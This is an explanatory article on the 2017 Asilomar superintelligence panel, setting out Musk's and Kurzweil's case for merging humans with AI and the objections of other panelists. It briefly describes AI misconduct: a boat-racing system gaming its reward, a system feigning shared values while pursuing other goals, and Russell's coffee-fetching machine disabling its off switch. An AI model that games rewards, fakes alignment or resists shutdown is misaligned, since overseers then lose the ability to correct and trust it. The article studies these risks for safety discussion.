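# Musk and Kurzweil on merging humans with AI: the 2017 Asilomar panel on superintelligence

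## The panel and the problem it discussed

On 7 January 2017, nine speakers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any person. The physicist Max Tegmark moderated the discussion, which ran for about an hour. Two of the nine advocated joining humans with such machines. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said that a fast link between brain and computer, together with wide access to AI, would make the future good. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author working at Google, was the best-known proponent of the view that people will merge with AI. Other speakers worried more about races between developers and about having enough time to test what they build.

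### The terms

A superintelligence is usually defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The wording is from *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from before 2000 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the nine panelists, and the fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, falls well short of this because it could do nothing but play Go. A machine that outdid the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at persuasion would be a candidate.

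Human-level AI, which is less capable than superintelligence, can do about everything a human mind can do. Many people call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence. One example would be a single system that could learn an unfamiliar office job from the instructions a new employee gets, and then learn the next job the same way.

The control problem is how to make sure that an AI more capable than its makers does what they want. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Cade Metz's 2018 New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* describes a small, harmless example of the problem. OpenAI trained a system to win points in a boat-racing video game, and it won them while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming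 other boats. The researchers could switch that system off, but Bostrom worries about one with a similarly wrong goal that is clever enough to stop them.

*Don't worry about superintelligence*, a journal article written in reply to Bostrom, argues that it is rational to proceed as if people will solve the problem, and that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits of AI. It still concedes that the existential threat is above zero.

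A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. One example is an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Metz reports that a few months after the panel, Musk unveiled Neuralink, a start-up backed by $100 million, to build such interfaces.

### The conference

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, organised the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. It was the sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. Geneticists had met at the same venue, Asilomar, in 1975 to debate whether their own research was safe.

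*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk had also given the institute $10 million in 2015. Two more panelists, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, served with Tegmark on the scientific organising committee. Four of the nine speakers had therefore helped to pay for the event or plan it, which is relevant when weighing their agreement that its subject is important.

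Superintelligence had one afternoon of the programme, and the rest covered jobs, law, ethics and the obstacles to human-level AI. This arrangement may have been deliberate. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, suggests that the respectable topics gave cover to researchers who wanted to hear about superintelligence but did not want to say so to colleagues. It calls the event partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research".

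The Saturday afternoon session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", began with talks by Shane Legg of the AI laboratory DeepMind, Bostrom and Tallinn, followed by the panel of nine. A later panel, whose members included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, discussed the technical research agenda. The organisers asked the nine what outcomes are likely if people succeed in building human-level AI, and then "What would we like to happen?" Musk's proposal answers the second question, describing a future to aim for rather than predicting that it will arrive.

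These were the speakers, with affiliations as Conn lists them and some details from Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*:

- Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015.
- Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google and author of *The Singularity Is Near*.
- Nick Bostrom, philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
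- Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that made AlphaGo.
- Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook.
- Bart Selman, computer scientist at Cornell, who had co-chaired an earlier expert panel on the long-term future of AI.
- David Chalmers, philosopher of mind at New York University.
- Sam Harris, author and commentator with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience.
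- Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute.

The conference's best-known product is the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted the principles from published reports, participants revised them in small groups, and only those supported by at least 90% of participants in a final survey were kept. Musk, Kurzweil and Hassabis all signed. Several principles concern superintelligence, including that AI that improves itself should be subject to strict safety measures and that superintelligence should serve all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

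None of the 23 principles mentions human augmentation. GeekWire pointed out this gap that same month, when it reported that Musk had tweeted about the principles and endorsed brain interfaces in the same series of tweets. The omission is more than a drafting oversight, because some of the wording assumes that people and AI systems stay separate. The principle on human control in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) reads: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". This is hard to apply to a person whose thinking runs partly on an AI system. The institute later called, in September 2025, for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

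### The record

Conference policy discouraged detailed reports of who said what, so that participants would not worry about how their words might look later. The panel is an exception because the Future of Life Institute posted videos with the speakers' approval. The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), sent out on 2 February, featured the video of this panel.

Nobody seems to have published a full transcript, so written quotations come from news stories and blogs. Those in Big Think are the easiest to check because they have timestamps. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* has the longest set of quotations, but also the roughest. It lists the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who asked a question from the floor, as "Eric Rinolson", and it names no speaker for a remark about regulators that Big Think credits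 to Musk. Metz quotes Musk as saying "we are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending", while the other version is "we are heading to superintelligence or civilization is destroyed". The meaning is the same, and the accounts are good enough to establish it, but they are a poor basis for any argument that depends on a speaker's exact words.

### The opening round

Thijs Pepping (2017) notes in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE* that the first three minutes of the video are quick questions, which each speaker could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". Two of the questions were whether superintelligence is possible and whether it will happen.

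Almost everyone said yes to both questions. Musk jokingly said "No" to one of them, but the published accounts differ on which. Metz places the joke at the question of whether superintelligence is possible. In his account, each speaker down the line said "Yes" until Musk's answer drew laughter from an audience familiar with his warnings. The Marketing AI Institute places it at the question of whether superintelligence will happen. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) roughly matches this second version, reporting a unanimous yes on possibility and Musk pretending to disagree about likelihood. The difference isn't substantive, since he was plainly joking in all three accounts.

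The serious qualifications came on the second question, whether superintelligence will actually happen. Bostrom answered "probably". Harris said yes, but added that a catastrophe or another world-changing event could prevent it.

The near-unanimity was due in large part to who was invited. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, gave senior AI researchers Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they expected it to be achieved. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people answered, 41% of those he approached. A quarter said "never", 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and nobody said within ten. Etzioni was at Asilomar, but he spoke on the morning panel about human-level AI, and no one on the afternoon panel represented the "never" view.

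### From human level to superintelligence

The speakers disagreed much more about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Several thought it would take years and others thought days, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

Musk's estimate was among the shortest. He said that once an AI is as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it might need only "a matter of days" to surpass everyone on Earth put together. This differs slightly from the claim under discussion. His interval starts later than human-level AI, at the best human mind instead of a typical one, which makes a short interval easier to believe. But it also ends later than Bostrom's definition requires, at all of humanity combined, which makes it harder to believe.

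The classic argument for a short interval comes from a 1965 passage by the mathematician Irving John Good, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity is also better at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine, which can build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

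Whether the loop explodes depends on how hard each step is. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, and every later redesign takes as much work as the first. The second redesign then takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole endless series fits within two years. If each redesign instead takes twice as much work as the one before, every step takes a year, and progress is rapid but not explosive. Good's argument doesn't show which supposition is closer to the truth, and a timescale of "days" would require something considerably more extreme than the first.

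AI researchers at the time mostly leaned towards the slower view. In the survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, and a 20% chance of explosive global technological improvement in the same period. Answers to the second question varied widely, with the middle half running from 5% to 50%.

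Selman questioned whether AI would reach human level in a single step. AI is many technologies, he said, and it will pass human level in some areas before others: "It will be an uneven process." If he is right, there may be no particular day when AI reaches human level, and by the time its weakest ability does, its strongest may be far beyond it. Kurzweil said that people dismiss each advance as not really AI, and that by the time they stop arguing about human-level AI they "will realize that it's been around for a few years". On either view, the interval could be well under way before people agree that it has begun.

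A fast transition would make control harder, because methods for controlling a system need testing and testing takes time. If superintelligence arrives years after human-level AI, developers can watch systems of intermediate ability fail, as the boat-racing system did, and correct the design while they can still switch it off. If the gap is only days, the first serious failure may come from a system they can no longer control. Good behaviour up to that point would be weak evidence of safety because, as the Slate Star Codex notes point out, people could watch a system act as if it shared human values without being able to see what it was really pursuing.

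Hassabis suggested on the panel that developers might agree to verify their systems, which could take three years. That is longer than Musk's interval, so developers would have to do the checking before the threshold, on systems weaker than the one that matters, or one of them would have to stop at the threshold and wait while competitors caught up. Harris said that a date 50 or 100 years away reassures only someone who knows how long it takes to build superintelligence safely.

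If the interval lasted only days, nobody could design, test and implant a new kind of brain-computer interface in that time, so any link meant to keep humans level with a superintelligence would also have to be working before the jump began.

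## What Musk and Kurzweil proposed

Musk and Kurzweil both want people to merge with AI by joining their minds to it so closely that the two act as one system. At Asilomar, Musk proposed this as a way to avoid a danger, while Kurzweil has for decades described it as something that is happening anyway.

### Musk's argument on the panel

Musk spoke informally, and his argument is spread over several answers. Put in order, and where possible in the words that Big Think transcribed, it goes like this:

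1. AI will surpass people unless civilization ends first. The thing to work out is therefore "what is a world that we would like to be in" once superintelligence exists.
2. People with phones and computers are already cyborgs, part human and part machine. Anyone with an internet link, Musk said, has more power than the President of the United States had 30 years earlier.
3. The weak point is bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second, and "particularly in the output", as the Trustless Computing Association has it. People take in a picture at a glance but reply with their fingers, which Musk called "meat sticks".
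4. A direct, high-bandwidth interface to the cortex would remove this limit. People's digital tools would then become a third or "tertiary" layer of the mind, "more fully symbiotic with the rest of us".
5. AI joined to people in this way would be "tied to the sum of individual human will".
6. Everyone must be able to have it. If only a small group did, its members could become "dictators" with "dominion over Earth".

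Near the end of the hour, Musk reduced this to two conditions: a fast link and the "democratization of AI", meaning that anyone who wants AI's powers can get them. He quoted the historian Lord Acton: "freedom consists of the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration". If both conditions hold, he said, "I think the future will be good".

The opening premise leaves out a third possibility, that governments or developers deliberately stop short of superintelligence. Musk gave no argument against this possibility. The claim about cyborgs makes the proposal look like a small step, since a brain interface would only speed up a connection people already have.

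The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. People want incompatible things, so combining their wills doesn't give an AI a single set of instructions. Musk seems to have imagined many people with an AI each, none of them strong enough to overrule the rest. That would explain why he wanted wide access as well as a fast link. But he also needed a reason to think that each AI would follow its owner, and for this he relied on an analogy with the brain.

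"Limbic system" is a loose name for a group of structures deep in the brain involved in emotion, motivation and memory. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, which people use for language, planning and reasoning. Musk said on the panel that the two "work together pretty well" because the bandwidth between them is good, but that the link to the digital layer is weak.

Musk explained the rest in 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*. He said the cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system but spends its time trying to keep the limbic system happy, so "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". His example was the enormous amount of thought people put into sex without intending to have children. If a simple layer can direct a clever one, perhaps a person could live peacefully with a third layer that is even cleverer.

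This picture of the brain is a simplification. Even if it is right, it shows only that a less intelligent system can control a more intelligent one, not that a new layer would take its goals from the old ones. The cortex evolved and developed in the same body as the limbic system, whereas a company would train the AI separately, and the AI could have its own goals before anyone connected it to a brain.

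Besides merging with AI, Musk supported regulating it. He told the panel that he was no great fan of regulators, but that aircraft, cars, drugs and food all have them and AI should too, because it is a risk to the public. On Fridman's podcast he added that regulation usually comes years after a disaster. He said carmakers fought seat belts even though the benefits had been known for a decade or more. Regulation could begin before the new kind of brain implant needed for merger is developed.

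### From the neural lace to Neuralink

Musk had described the third, digital layer at the Code Conference, a technology industry event, about seven months before the panel. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016) reports that he wanted to keep humans from becoming something like pets of a superintelligence. "Neural lace", a name he took from science fiction, means a fine interface implanted in the cortex. He suggested it might reach the neurons through veins and arteries. He called the digital layer the solution that "seems maybe the best one", and said that if nobody else built it, he probably should.

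On 13 February 2017, five weeks after Asilomar, Musk quantified the bandwidth problem in a speech at the World Government Summit in Dubai, covered in The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017). He said that computers communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while people manage about ten. At those rates, a person would need more than 3,000 years to send what a computer sends in one second. He said a high-bandwidth interface would help to achieve symbiosis and "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

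The journalist Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, dates the founding of Neuralink, Musk's company for merging humans with AI, to 2016, so at Asilomar Musk was recommending a product he had already begun to develop. The public didn't hear of the company until spring 2017.

In April 2017 the blogger Tim Urban, who had talked to Musk and his team, explained the idea at length in a 36,400-word Wait But Why essay, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. The Kurzweil Library's *Elon Musk wants to enhance us as superhuman cyborgs* (2017) gives the main quotations. Musk particularly feared that a small group would monopolize AI or that the AI would "go rogue". With a tight enough symbiosis, he said, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'" because "it would be you", and it would relate to the cortex as the cortex does to the limbic system. This is a stronger form of the fifth premise, because it makes AI part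 of the human rather than only tying it to human will, as on the panel.

Musk also told Urban that people without disabilities might be able to use such a device in eight to ten years, or between April 2025 and April 2027. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied, "And I say it's not going to happen." The article has been right so far, as Neuralink's implants are still for patients with serious medical conditions.

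Musk later made wide access part of Neuralink's purpose too. In a 2018 television interview, summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said the company should bring about a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise it "in a purely digital form". A year later he told Fridman that a machine would have to do the surgery, as in laser eye treatment, because neurosurgeons could never operate on enough people. He wanted many people to have the surgery because "we want the future to be determined by a large number of humans".

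### Staying useful and staying in control

In his Dubai speech, Musk also warned that people may have nothing to contribute once machines do everything better and faster. This usefulness problem is easily confused with the control problem.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. Musk told Urban that people who fail to merge may end up "like a house cat", then called that "a good outcome, by the way". Nothing is wrong with the owner's goals, since the cat is treated kindly and lives comfortably, but the cat is of no use to the owner and makes none of the decisions. Conversely, a person with a very fast link might be a valuable component of a larger system and still have no say in what it does.

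Bandwidth affects people's usefulness more directly than their control over AI. Someone who can exchange information with a machine quickly can take part in work that would otherwise go on without them. A faster channel also helps with control if the problem is that people can't explain what they want in enough detail, but it helps much less if the AI understands what they want and pursues something else.

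Musk has moved away from the idea that people would matter by keeping pace with AI. He conceded to Fridman that people "will not be able to be smarter than a digital supercomputer", and concluded, "if you cannot beat them, join them". In a 2024 interview, quoted on MuskWiki, he said that average human output over a whole day is below one bit per second, and suggested that people could offer a superintelligence their will, supplying the wants while the machine supplied the ability. This fits the limbic analogy well, but it makes people's usefulness depend on control, because human wants are useful only to a machine that is disposed to act on them.

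Musk's most recent statement is more modest about control than the one in Dubai. On 23 September 2026 he told China's state broadcaster that even if AI is friendly and willing to serve people, they communicate too slowly with it, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). For the AI, he said, it would be like a person talking to a tree. He now put the human peak at about 100 bits per second instead of ten, which makes little difference beside a trillion. He said any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment, the match between what people want and what machines do. In this version, the AI is already friendly and the link makes it better at helping. A longer report, 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), adds that Musk admitted present devices fall far short of the bandwidth he wants.

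### Kurzweil's theory of merger

The published quotations from the panel include little of Kurzweil's theory. Apart from his remark that people will be slow to recognise human-level AI, they are about politics. In the Trustless Computing Association's version, he imagined technologists doing their job perfectly and creating the safest and most beneficial AI possible, while the political system becomes "totalitarian and evil". He concluded that part of the struggle is over politics and social policy. The ethicist Patrick Lin, who was in the audience, recalled something similar in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), paraphrasing Kurzweil as saying that even with perfect AI there is "a social and political problem to guard against abuse of that power".

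Kurzweil explained the theory itself elsewhere, to an audience of young policy professionals later in 2017. The transcript is the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. The theory centres on the neocortex, the evolutionarily newer tissue that makes up most of the human cortex. Kurzweil describes it as a hierarchy of about 300 million modules, with more abstract thinking towards the top. He says our ancestors developed large foreheads about two million years ago and gained extra neocortex, which they put at the top of the hierarchy, and that this made language, music, humour and science possible.

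The growth then had to stop, because babies with larger heads could not have been born. Computers in the cloud have no such limit. Kurzweil expects tiny medical robots to enter the brain and connect the neocortex to simulated neocortex in the cloud. This new layer would sit at the top of the hierarchy, as the earlier growth did, and people would invent forms of expression as hard to explain to us as music is to an animal.

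He regards the merger as already under way. He called phones "brain extenders" and said that whether they are inside or outside the body is "an arbitrary distinction". A phone also illustrates how the next stage would work, because it multiplies its own small computing power by using many machines elsewhere.

Kurzweil gets his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the price and performance of information technology improve exponentially. He likes the example of the Human Genome Project, which had collected 1% of the genome after seven years. Critics concluded it would take 700 years. Kurzweil pointed out that the total was doubling every year and that 1% is only seven doublings from 100%, and the project finished about seven years later.

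In the introduction to his 2024 book, Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That works out at one doubling every sixteen months or so, somewhat slower than the yearly halving of prices he described in 2017 but still very fast. His main forecasts are these:

- Human-level AI by 2029, a date he has given since 1999. He put the consensus at Asilomar at 20 to 30 years from 2017.
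- A direct link from the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s. In 2017 he told a questioner who had suggested 2030 that it "won't be till 2035". By 2024, in a summary of the book, Kurzweil, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, had moved it to the late 2030s.
- The Singularity around 2045. He uses the word for the point at which people have merged with AI and expanded their minds with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving them millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

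The trend supports the first forecast better than the second. Cheaper computing makes AI cheaper to train and the cloud cheaper to use. It doesn't show that a robot the size of a blood cell can position itself among living neurons and exchange signals with them without doing harm. Kurzweil counts engineering at smaller scales among his accelerating trends, but the long, smooth curve he presents is for computations per dollar.

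### Where the two disagree

Musk proposes merger as a remedy, but someone has to build the interface and it might not work. In 2019 he would say only that the chance of success was "above zero percent". Kurzweil predicts merger, and he also thinks it describes human nature. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he says of machines that use language, "It did not come from Mars. We created that". He told the Council on Foreign Relations almost the same thing nine years earlier.

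Musk's plan fails if nobody can build a fast enough interface in time. Kurzweil could still say that people are merging with AI through their phones, which makes his claim harder to refute. But it also makes the claim less comforting, because owning a phone offers no protection against an AI with the wrong goals.

The stronger form of Kurzweil's view does concern control. In a passage from his 2024 book quoted by Nautilus, he writes that AIs "will become part of us", so that whatever they do will be our own doing. Musk's "it would be you" is nearly the same claim. Both men assume that whatever joins a person's thinking becomes that person, but a sceptic would say that the person might become part of the AI.

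Musk and Kurzweil disagree less than they used to about whether the connection must go inside the head. Musk has always held that phones are too slow. Kurzweil was indifferent in 2017 but now holds a similar view. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, a company working on brain interfaces that don't require surgery, and described phones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain", Kurzweil said.

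The remaining disagreement is about method. For a Neuralink implant, a surgeon removes a piece of skull and a robot sews threads carrying electrodes into the cortex. Subsense hopes people will instead inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. The company is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September was a non-working mock-up.

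Musk's and Kurzweil's timetables conflict in a way that matters for safety. Musk told Fridman that the interface should exist before superintelligence, "or at least not long after it". Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it, with the link to the cloud following in the late 2030s. If he is right about both dates, AI will be ahead of people for most of a decade before anyone fully merges with it. Musk's argument implies that this is the period to worry about, but Kurzweil doesn't treat it as an emergency because he thinks of AI as an extension of humanity from the start.

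Musk's own recent dates leave a similar gap. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (July 2026), he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten. Two months later he named "biological enhancement", including Neuralink's work, as his bet for the coming decade. He may expect the interface to come too late, or he may no longer expect it to give people control. Either way, the July forecast is hard to reconcile with the future he described at Asilomar.

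To prevent misuse, Musk relied on wide access and regulators, and in July he also proposed that rival laboratories review each other's most advanced models. Kurzweil expects wide access to come about by itself. He said in 2017 that only the rich can afford a technology while it works badly, and that by the time it works well it is "virtually free". He had less to offer against a hostile AI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable", so the best course is to avoid having such an enemy, and the next best is to have an even more intelligent AI on one's own side. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, concedes that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also be used to carry one out.

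His long-term strategy, which he called "not foolproof", is for people to practise good values now, so that the AI which grows out of their society will share them. This connects his theory to his remark on the panel, because if AI becomes part of people, the danger from AI becomes the danger from people, and bad government is a large part of that. In 2017 the Kurzweil Library asked how anyone could be sure that a repressive government would not spy on or control brains connected to Neuralink. Giving everyone an interface wouldn't prevent that, and would put more brains within the government's reach.

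## How the other panelists responded

In the published quotations from the panel, the other speakers say little about brain implants and talk mostly about races between developers, time for testing, and consciousness. Elsewhere, several of them have discussed merging humans with AI. Some of their remarks on stage conflict with Musk's call for wide access to AI.

### Bostrom on giving the leader time

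Bostrom told the panel that the speed of AI progress is hard to change because such large forces drive it. He thought it would be easier to influence the gap between the first developer and the next. According to the Trustless Computing Association, he wanted the first developer to have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition to superintelligence. He had suggested the same thing in his talk that afternoon. *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (pinouchon, 2017) says the talk was about how the control problem and the governance problem interact.

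The lead is one such interaction. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend five months testing and still finish first. If the rival is three weeks behind, it will finish first if the developer spends those five months testing. So even a developer that knows how to make its system safe may not have time to do it.

Bostrom doubted that the transition could go slowly unless only one project was able to make it. He said this was perhaps a reason to keep AI restricted and unified, which is nearly the opposite of what Musk wanted. Musk feared that a small group with superintelligence would become dictators, while Bostrom feared that if many groups were close to superintelligence, none could take the time to be careful. Both fears can be justified at once. One way to reconcile them would be for a single developer to test its system properly and then share it with everyone, but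 people would have to trust that developer to give up its advantage.

Bostrom still favours a short pause before full deployment. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, he argued that long delays would lead to the deaths of many people alive today, because advanced AI could speed up medicine. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and pause only then.

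### Bostrom's argument about implants

Bostrom had considered brain implants three years before the panel, in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. He concluded that they are an unlikely route to superintelligence, for these reasons:

1. Surgery is risky. Electrodes can cause infection and bleeding, move out of place, or damage a patient's thinking. Bostrom cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Someone with a severe illness may accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return.
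2. Most of the benefits are available without surgery. A healthy person can already use a computer through the eyes and hands, which is far cheaper and safer. It is easier to restore a lost ability, as a cochlear implant does for deaf people, than to improve on a working brain.
3. The brain's own processing is the limit. Sending in more data does little good unless the brain can make sense of it faster, and almost the whole brain is involved in making sense of it. An engineer would therefore have to build something that does the work of a whole brain. That would be a human-level AI, and it would work just as well outside the skull.

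*SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, also argues that there is no standard format for sending thoughts directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

The first reason may weaken as surgery improves. The Parkinson's evidence also comes from electrodes placed deep in the brain, while Neuralink puts its threads in the cortex, so the side effects could differ. The second reason is stronger for information entering the brain than for information leaving it, and Musk complained mainly about output.

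The third point is the hardest for Musk to answer, because he wants to speed up the brain's connection to computers without changing the brain itself. Kurzweil's theory answers it better, because his simulated neocortex would add processing capacity. Bostrom would likely object that the simulated part would then do most of the thinking, so the result would be mostly an AI.

None of this directly addresses Musk's claim about control. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav points out that the chapter is about whether implants could produce superintelligence, not whether they could help people control it. Critics of Neuralink have cited the chapter as though it covered both questions. An implant that couldn't make people superintelligent could still help them tell a separate AI what they want.

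### Hassabis on races

When asked what people should work on now, Hassabis chose coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers neglect safety because it doesn't make their systems more capable and may even hold them back. He proposed that the most capable developers agree on safety procedures and allow time for verification. He expected this to be hard on a global scale, with national governments involved.

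Slate Star Codex reports that others at the conference had the same worry. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the winner gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. Each might prefer that both teams test, but a team that tests alone loses. An agreement therefore helps only if each side can check that the other keeps it. The attendees, mostly American and European, realised that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

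33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) reprints the Asilomar principle on race avoidance, under which teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The principle does not specify who would check that they do.

A race would also tempt companies developing brain implants to shorten their trials so they could finish before superintelligence arrives. Surgeons need years to find out what an implant does to the people who have it.

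Hassabis also said that people had not thought enough about how many AIs there should be or who would set their goals, and he treated both questions as open. Musk's proposal answers both questions if he meant that many people would each have an AI that follows its owner. In a later World Economic Forum podcast, Hassabis said that after human-level AI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory".

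### The winner-take-all question

Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist in the audience, took up Musk's remarks about democratization. The day before, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had said that people care about their relative as well as their absolute income. Brynjolfsson asked whether AI tends to be winner-take-all, because whoever is ahead can pull further ahead, or whether access could be more widespread. He also asked what mechanisms would lead to the widely shared prosperity Musk had suggested.

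It isn't clear whether Musk was answering Brynjolfsson's question when he quoted Lord Acton on freedom and the distribution of power. Big Think places the quotation at 51:47 in the video, just after Musk's two conditions for a good future, but doesn't mention the question. The Trustless Computing Association prints the question without an answer. Musk had evidently mentioned democratization before Brynjolfsson spoke, so the quotation could have come before or after the question.

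Acton's remark is a reason to want power spread widely, but it doesn't answer Brynjolfsson's question, which was whether AI would concentrate power anyway and what could prevent that. Bostrom's comments imply that AI would concentrate power, since he thought the first developer would have a huge advantage.

Brain implants might even make the problem worse. If they make their users more productive, the first people to have them could use the extra income to buy better ones. Kurzweil generally answers that technology becomes almost free once it works well, but a few years of exclusive use might let the early users get far ahead.

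### Harris on what will be built first

On stage, Harris warned against taking comfort from distant dates for superintelligence. Russell made the same point in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, arguing that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem.

Harris said humanity already suffers from having too little intelligence, because with more of it people might cure diseases such as cancer. He did not conclude that people should do without AI.

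He had directly criticised merging with AI in a 2016 TED talk. Some people, he said, expect AI to share human values because it will be grafted onto human brains. He allowed that this might be the safest course, but said people normally establish that a technology is safe before putting it in their heads.

He also objected that superintelligence would probably arrive before the merger that was supposed to make it safe. Joining a mind seamlessly to a superintelligence requires a more or less complete science of the brain as well as the superintelligence itself, so building the superintelligence alone is easier. Companies and governments that believe they are in a race will probably do that first.

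This argument assumes only that solving a second hard problem takes extra time and that developers won't wait. It doesn't require merger to be impossible, or even very difficult. Musk could reply that interfaces can be useful without being seamless, and that surgeons already implant them in patients without a complete theory of the brain. But he claimed that the AI "would be you", and a rudimentary interface is probably not enough for that.

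Musk seems to accept that the order matters, and he founded Neuralink to speed up work on the interface. But to reverse the order, Neuralink would have to outpace the much larger AI industry. Kurzweil forecasts the two technologies in the same order as Harris.

### Russell on machines that defer to people

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, because people can't specify everything they care about. In an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he used the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will realise that it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it will disable the switch. Russell wants developers to build machines that try to achieve what people want but are uncertain what that is. Such a machine has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person reaching for it probably knows something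 the machine doesn't.

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing the owner 20. If it goes ahead without asking, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it lets the owner stop a harmful plan, the loss disappears and the average rises to 8. Now suppose the machine is 99% sure the plan is good. Going ahead is worth 9.7 points and deferring is worth 9.9, so a loss of just over 0.2 points from waiting would be enough to make it act alone.

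Russell also concludes that the margin of safety shrinks as the machine becomes surer of what people want. The calculation also assumes that the owner can recognise a harmful plan, which is doubtful if the machine is much more intelligent than the owner. According to Slate Star Codex, technical researchers at Asilomar thought the approach was possible but would mean redesigning reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) from the ground up.

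A fast brain link might help a machine learn what its owner wants, but the owner's safety would come from the machine deferring to them. Developers have to build in that deference whether or not the owner has an implant.

In September 2020, shortly after Musk showed a Neuralink chip, Russell discussed Musk's idea in an interview with Anna Zagórna for a Polish website. He called merging with AI mainly a defensive strategy, to give people a chance of not losing outright to superintelligent machines. If people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, he said, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

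That objection to the future Musk describes would stand even if the implants worked. Russell added that if they did work, everyone would have to get one or become a second-class person. Making the surgery widely available, as Musk wants, doesn't remove this pressure. Once nearly everyone has an implant, refusing one could mean losing the ability to compete for a job. People could then have little choice, despite Musk's condition that anyone can have AI's powers "if they want it." Russell also warned that attackers might get into brains connected to the internet and control them.

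Russell also rejects whole-brain emulation, meaning a working electronic copy of a brain. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, he argues that people wouldn't understand how the resulting system works and so would have little chance of controlling it.

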